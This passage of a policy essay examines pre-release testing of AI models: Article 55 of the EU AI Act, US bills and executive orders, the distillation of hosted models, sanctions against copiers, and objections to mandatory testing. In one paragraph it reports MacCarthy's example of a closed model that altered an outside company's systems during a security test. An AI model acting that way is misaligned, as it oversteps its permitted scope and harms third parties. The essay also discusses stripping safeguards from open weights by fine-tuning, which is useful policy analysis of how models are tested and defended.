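Developers can share test results without making them public. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) distinguishes disclosure to the public, to the government and to an outside auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement. Toner heads a research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. She considers results on hacking, biological weapons and nuclear weapons well suited to direct disclosure to the government. This would largely avoid helping attackers, but it could make companies more afraid of liability unless the law limited how officials and courts could use the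 results.

Of these explanations, the difference between private and public losses fits the evidence best, because it explains both why companies invest heavily in preventing copying and why tampering tests remain rare even though they are cheap. The lack of standards makes the problem worse because a developer can skip these tests without looking unusual.

### What the law requires

Some governments now require tests, while others have concentrated on punishing copiers. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

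| Measure | Status | Does it require a test before release? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for models with systemic risk | Apply since August 2025 | Yes, for open and closed models |
| California's frontier AI law | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish risk assessments, but they choose the tests |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar to California's law |
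| US executive order of 2 June 2026 | Signed | No, government testing is voluntary |
| American AI Security Act | Introduced on 10 November, in committee | Yes, a government review |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced on 23 July, in committee in September | It requires risk plans and outside review |
| White House memorandum of April 2026 | Issued on 23 April | No, it concerns copying |
| H.R. 8283, the model theft bill | A House committee approved it on 22 April | No, it would punish copying |
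| AI Cyber Defense Act | Introduced on 22 October, in committee | No, it would create voluntary standards |

The EU has the strongest testing duty in force. Article 55 of its AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks and protect the models against cyberattacks. The Act exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not if they pose systemic risk. The cybersecurity duty matters less once a model's weights are public, because attackers can download them instead of stealing them.

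The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of this number is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

A model that uses 40 billion parameters per token and trains on 30 trillion tokens needs about 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is just below the threshold. The European Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk. If it doesn't, the developer could publish a fairly capable model without having to do adversarial testing under the Act.

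These duties applied during nine of the 16 months that the RAND review covers, and most model families still met none of the review's approaches. This doesn't show that the Act failed, because many of the models may have been below the threshold and the Commission couldn't impose fines until August 2026.

Regulators also have to keep tests proportionate. *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations* (Mougán, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to decide whether the information a test provides justifies its burden on the developer. A test must first be suitable, meaning it provides meaningful information about the risk. Malicious fine-tuning would meet that standard despite its higher cost, but refusal tests of published weights would not.

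California's law covers frontier models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its full requirements apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which excludes many start-ups that publish weights. Illinois also has a frontier safety law. The FRONTIER Act would replace three states' laws, including these two, with federal rules, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

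The federal government relies on voluntary testing. Under the June executive order, developers can give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, reports that the programme apparently excludes open-weight models. If so, it leaves out the models that providers can't repair after release.

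MacCarthy's example of the problem is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that altered an outside company's systems during a security test. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version. He argues that publishing the weights should not exempt that version from the testing its predecessor would face.

The American AI Security Act would make testing compulsory. Developers would have to give the National Security Agency access to a covered model before releasing it, and again after substantial changes. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, to look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline. An agency with too few experts could therefore delay a model's release without testing it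 properly.

None of these US measures requires a provider to test how easily outsiders can copy its hosted model. The April memorandum accuses foreign entities, mostly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American models. Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026) describes the memorandum as a promise to act against those entities. H.R. 8283 would direct the government to identify copiers in China and Russia and consider sanctioning them or putting them on a trade blacklist. Bills that don't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

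Democrats will then control both chambers of Congress. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect closer oversight of AI companies, but they consider its form unclear and think the states may act faster.

### Government help against copying

Developers can close accounts used for copying, but they can't punish a foreign rival that opens new ones. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues that copying continues because its expected cost is trivial compared with its value. If copying saves a rival $50 million and has a 10% chance of being punished, the penalty would have to exceed $500 million to make copying unprofitable, and only governments can impose a penalty that large.

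The memo recommends that the US government consider adding copiers to the Entity List, which would restrict their access to American technology. It also suggests sanctions under a 2022 law against the theft of trade secrets. Once the president identifies an offender, the law requires at least five of twelve possible sanctions. It can also apply to companies that provide significant support for the theft, which might include the proxy services that resell access. The memo acknowledges that treating a model's capabilities as a trade secret would be a new interpretation.

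Defenders also struggle to combine what they know. A copier can spread its requests across OpenAI's own service, Microsoft's and Amazon's, so each company sees only part of the campaign. CNAS points out that privacy rules and legal limits make it hard for these companies to share live information. Routing services, which pass customers' requests to many models, can hide who sent them.

IAPS therefore wants the standards agency NIST to develop a framework for detecting and preventing copying, mainly to help smaller providers that lack expertise. The AI Cyber Defense Act would give NIST a similar task. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* reports that NIST would have to publish its standards within a year of establishing them, but would have no separate deadline for developing them.

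Toner agrees that Chinese companies copy American models, but she doubts that copying is the main reason they keep up. Thieves can also steal weights, research ideas or training data, and strict measures against distillation may block honest customers. She prefers measures that address several threats, such as sharing intelligence and helping companies monitor misuse.

Government help against copying would also go mostly to companies that already have a strong reason to protect themselves. Such help can be justified where companies lack the power to act, as with sanctions or sharing information between competitors, but it doesn't help the victims of misused open weights.

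### Objections to a mandatory test

A compulsory test could favour large companies. A $2 million test would add 0.2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run, but 10% to the cost of a $20 million one. Start-ups that give their weights away also have trouble raising money, according to Hedlin. If they stopped publishing their weights, customers would depend more on a few closed providers, as the signatories of the July 2026 open letter fear.

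Governments could reduce this burden by exempting weaker models and paying for shared tools. Hedlin's proposal to pay developers for open models that meet safety standards would also help, because a developer whose model passed could recover the cost of testing. But the payment would come only on delivery, so a start-up would still need money to train and test the model first.

Another objection is that an American test would not cover foreign models. Chinese models' share of companies' token use on OpenRouter, a routing service, rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the first week of July 2026, according to figures @IT cites. Raschka puts Amazon's open model Ergo 84 days behind the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. A 60-day review that delayed only Ergo would have widened that gap to 144 days.

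MacCarthy replies that the US could require foreign models to pass the same tests before they enter its market. It could order Hugging Face and cloud companies to stop distributing or hosting those that failed. This would curb ordinary business use and keep dangerous models from some casual criminals. It would do much less to stop a determined attacker, who needs only one copy from a foreign site. MacCarthy accepts that reaching companies and users abroad would take international cooperation, particularly with China.

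A ban on every open model would be far broader than a ban on those that fail a test. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that Washington debated a ban and decided against it. The arguments against that ban, such as the value of open models to start-ups and researchers, are weaker for a model that has shown dangerous abilities in a test.

Some critics think testing open models is pointless because attackers can remove the safeguards. That is a good objection to a law that only requires developers to test the released version, but not to one that also requires them to fine-tune the model as an attacker would and test the result.

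A more modest law could require developers to report such tests without giving officials the power to block a release. Toner describes transparency as a minimum that experts with very different political views agree on. A reporting duty would cost less than a full government review and would reveal which companies had done no tampering tests. But a developer could still publish a model after reporting a bad result, though it might wait for fear of lawsuits or lost customers.
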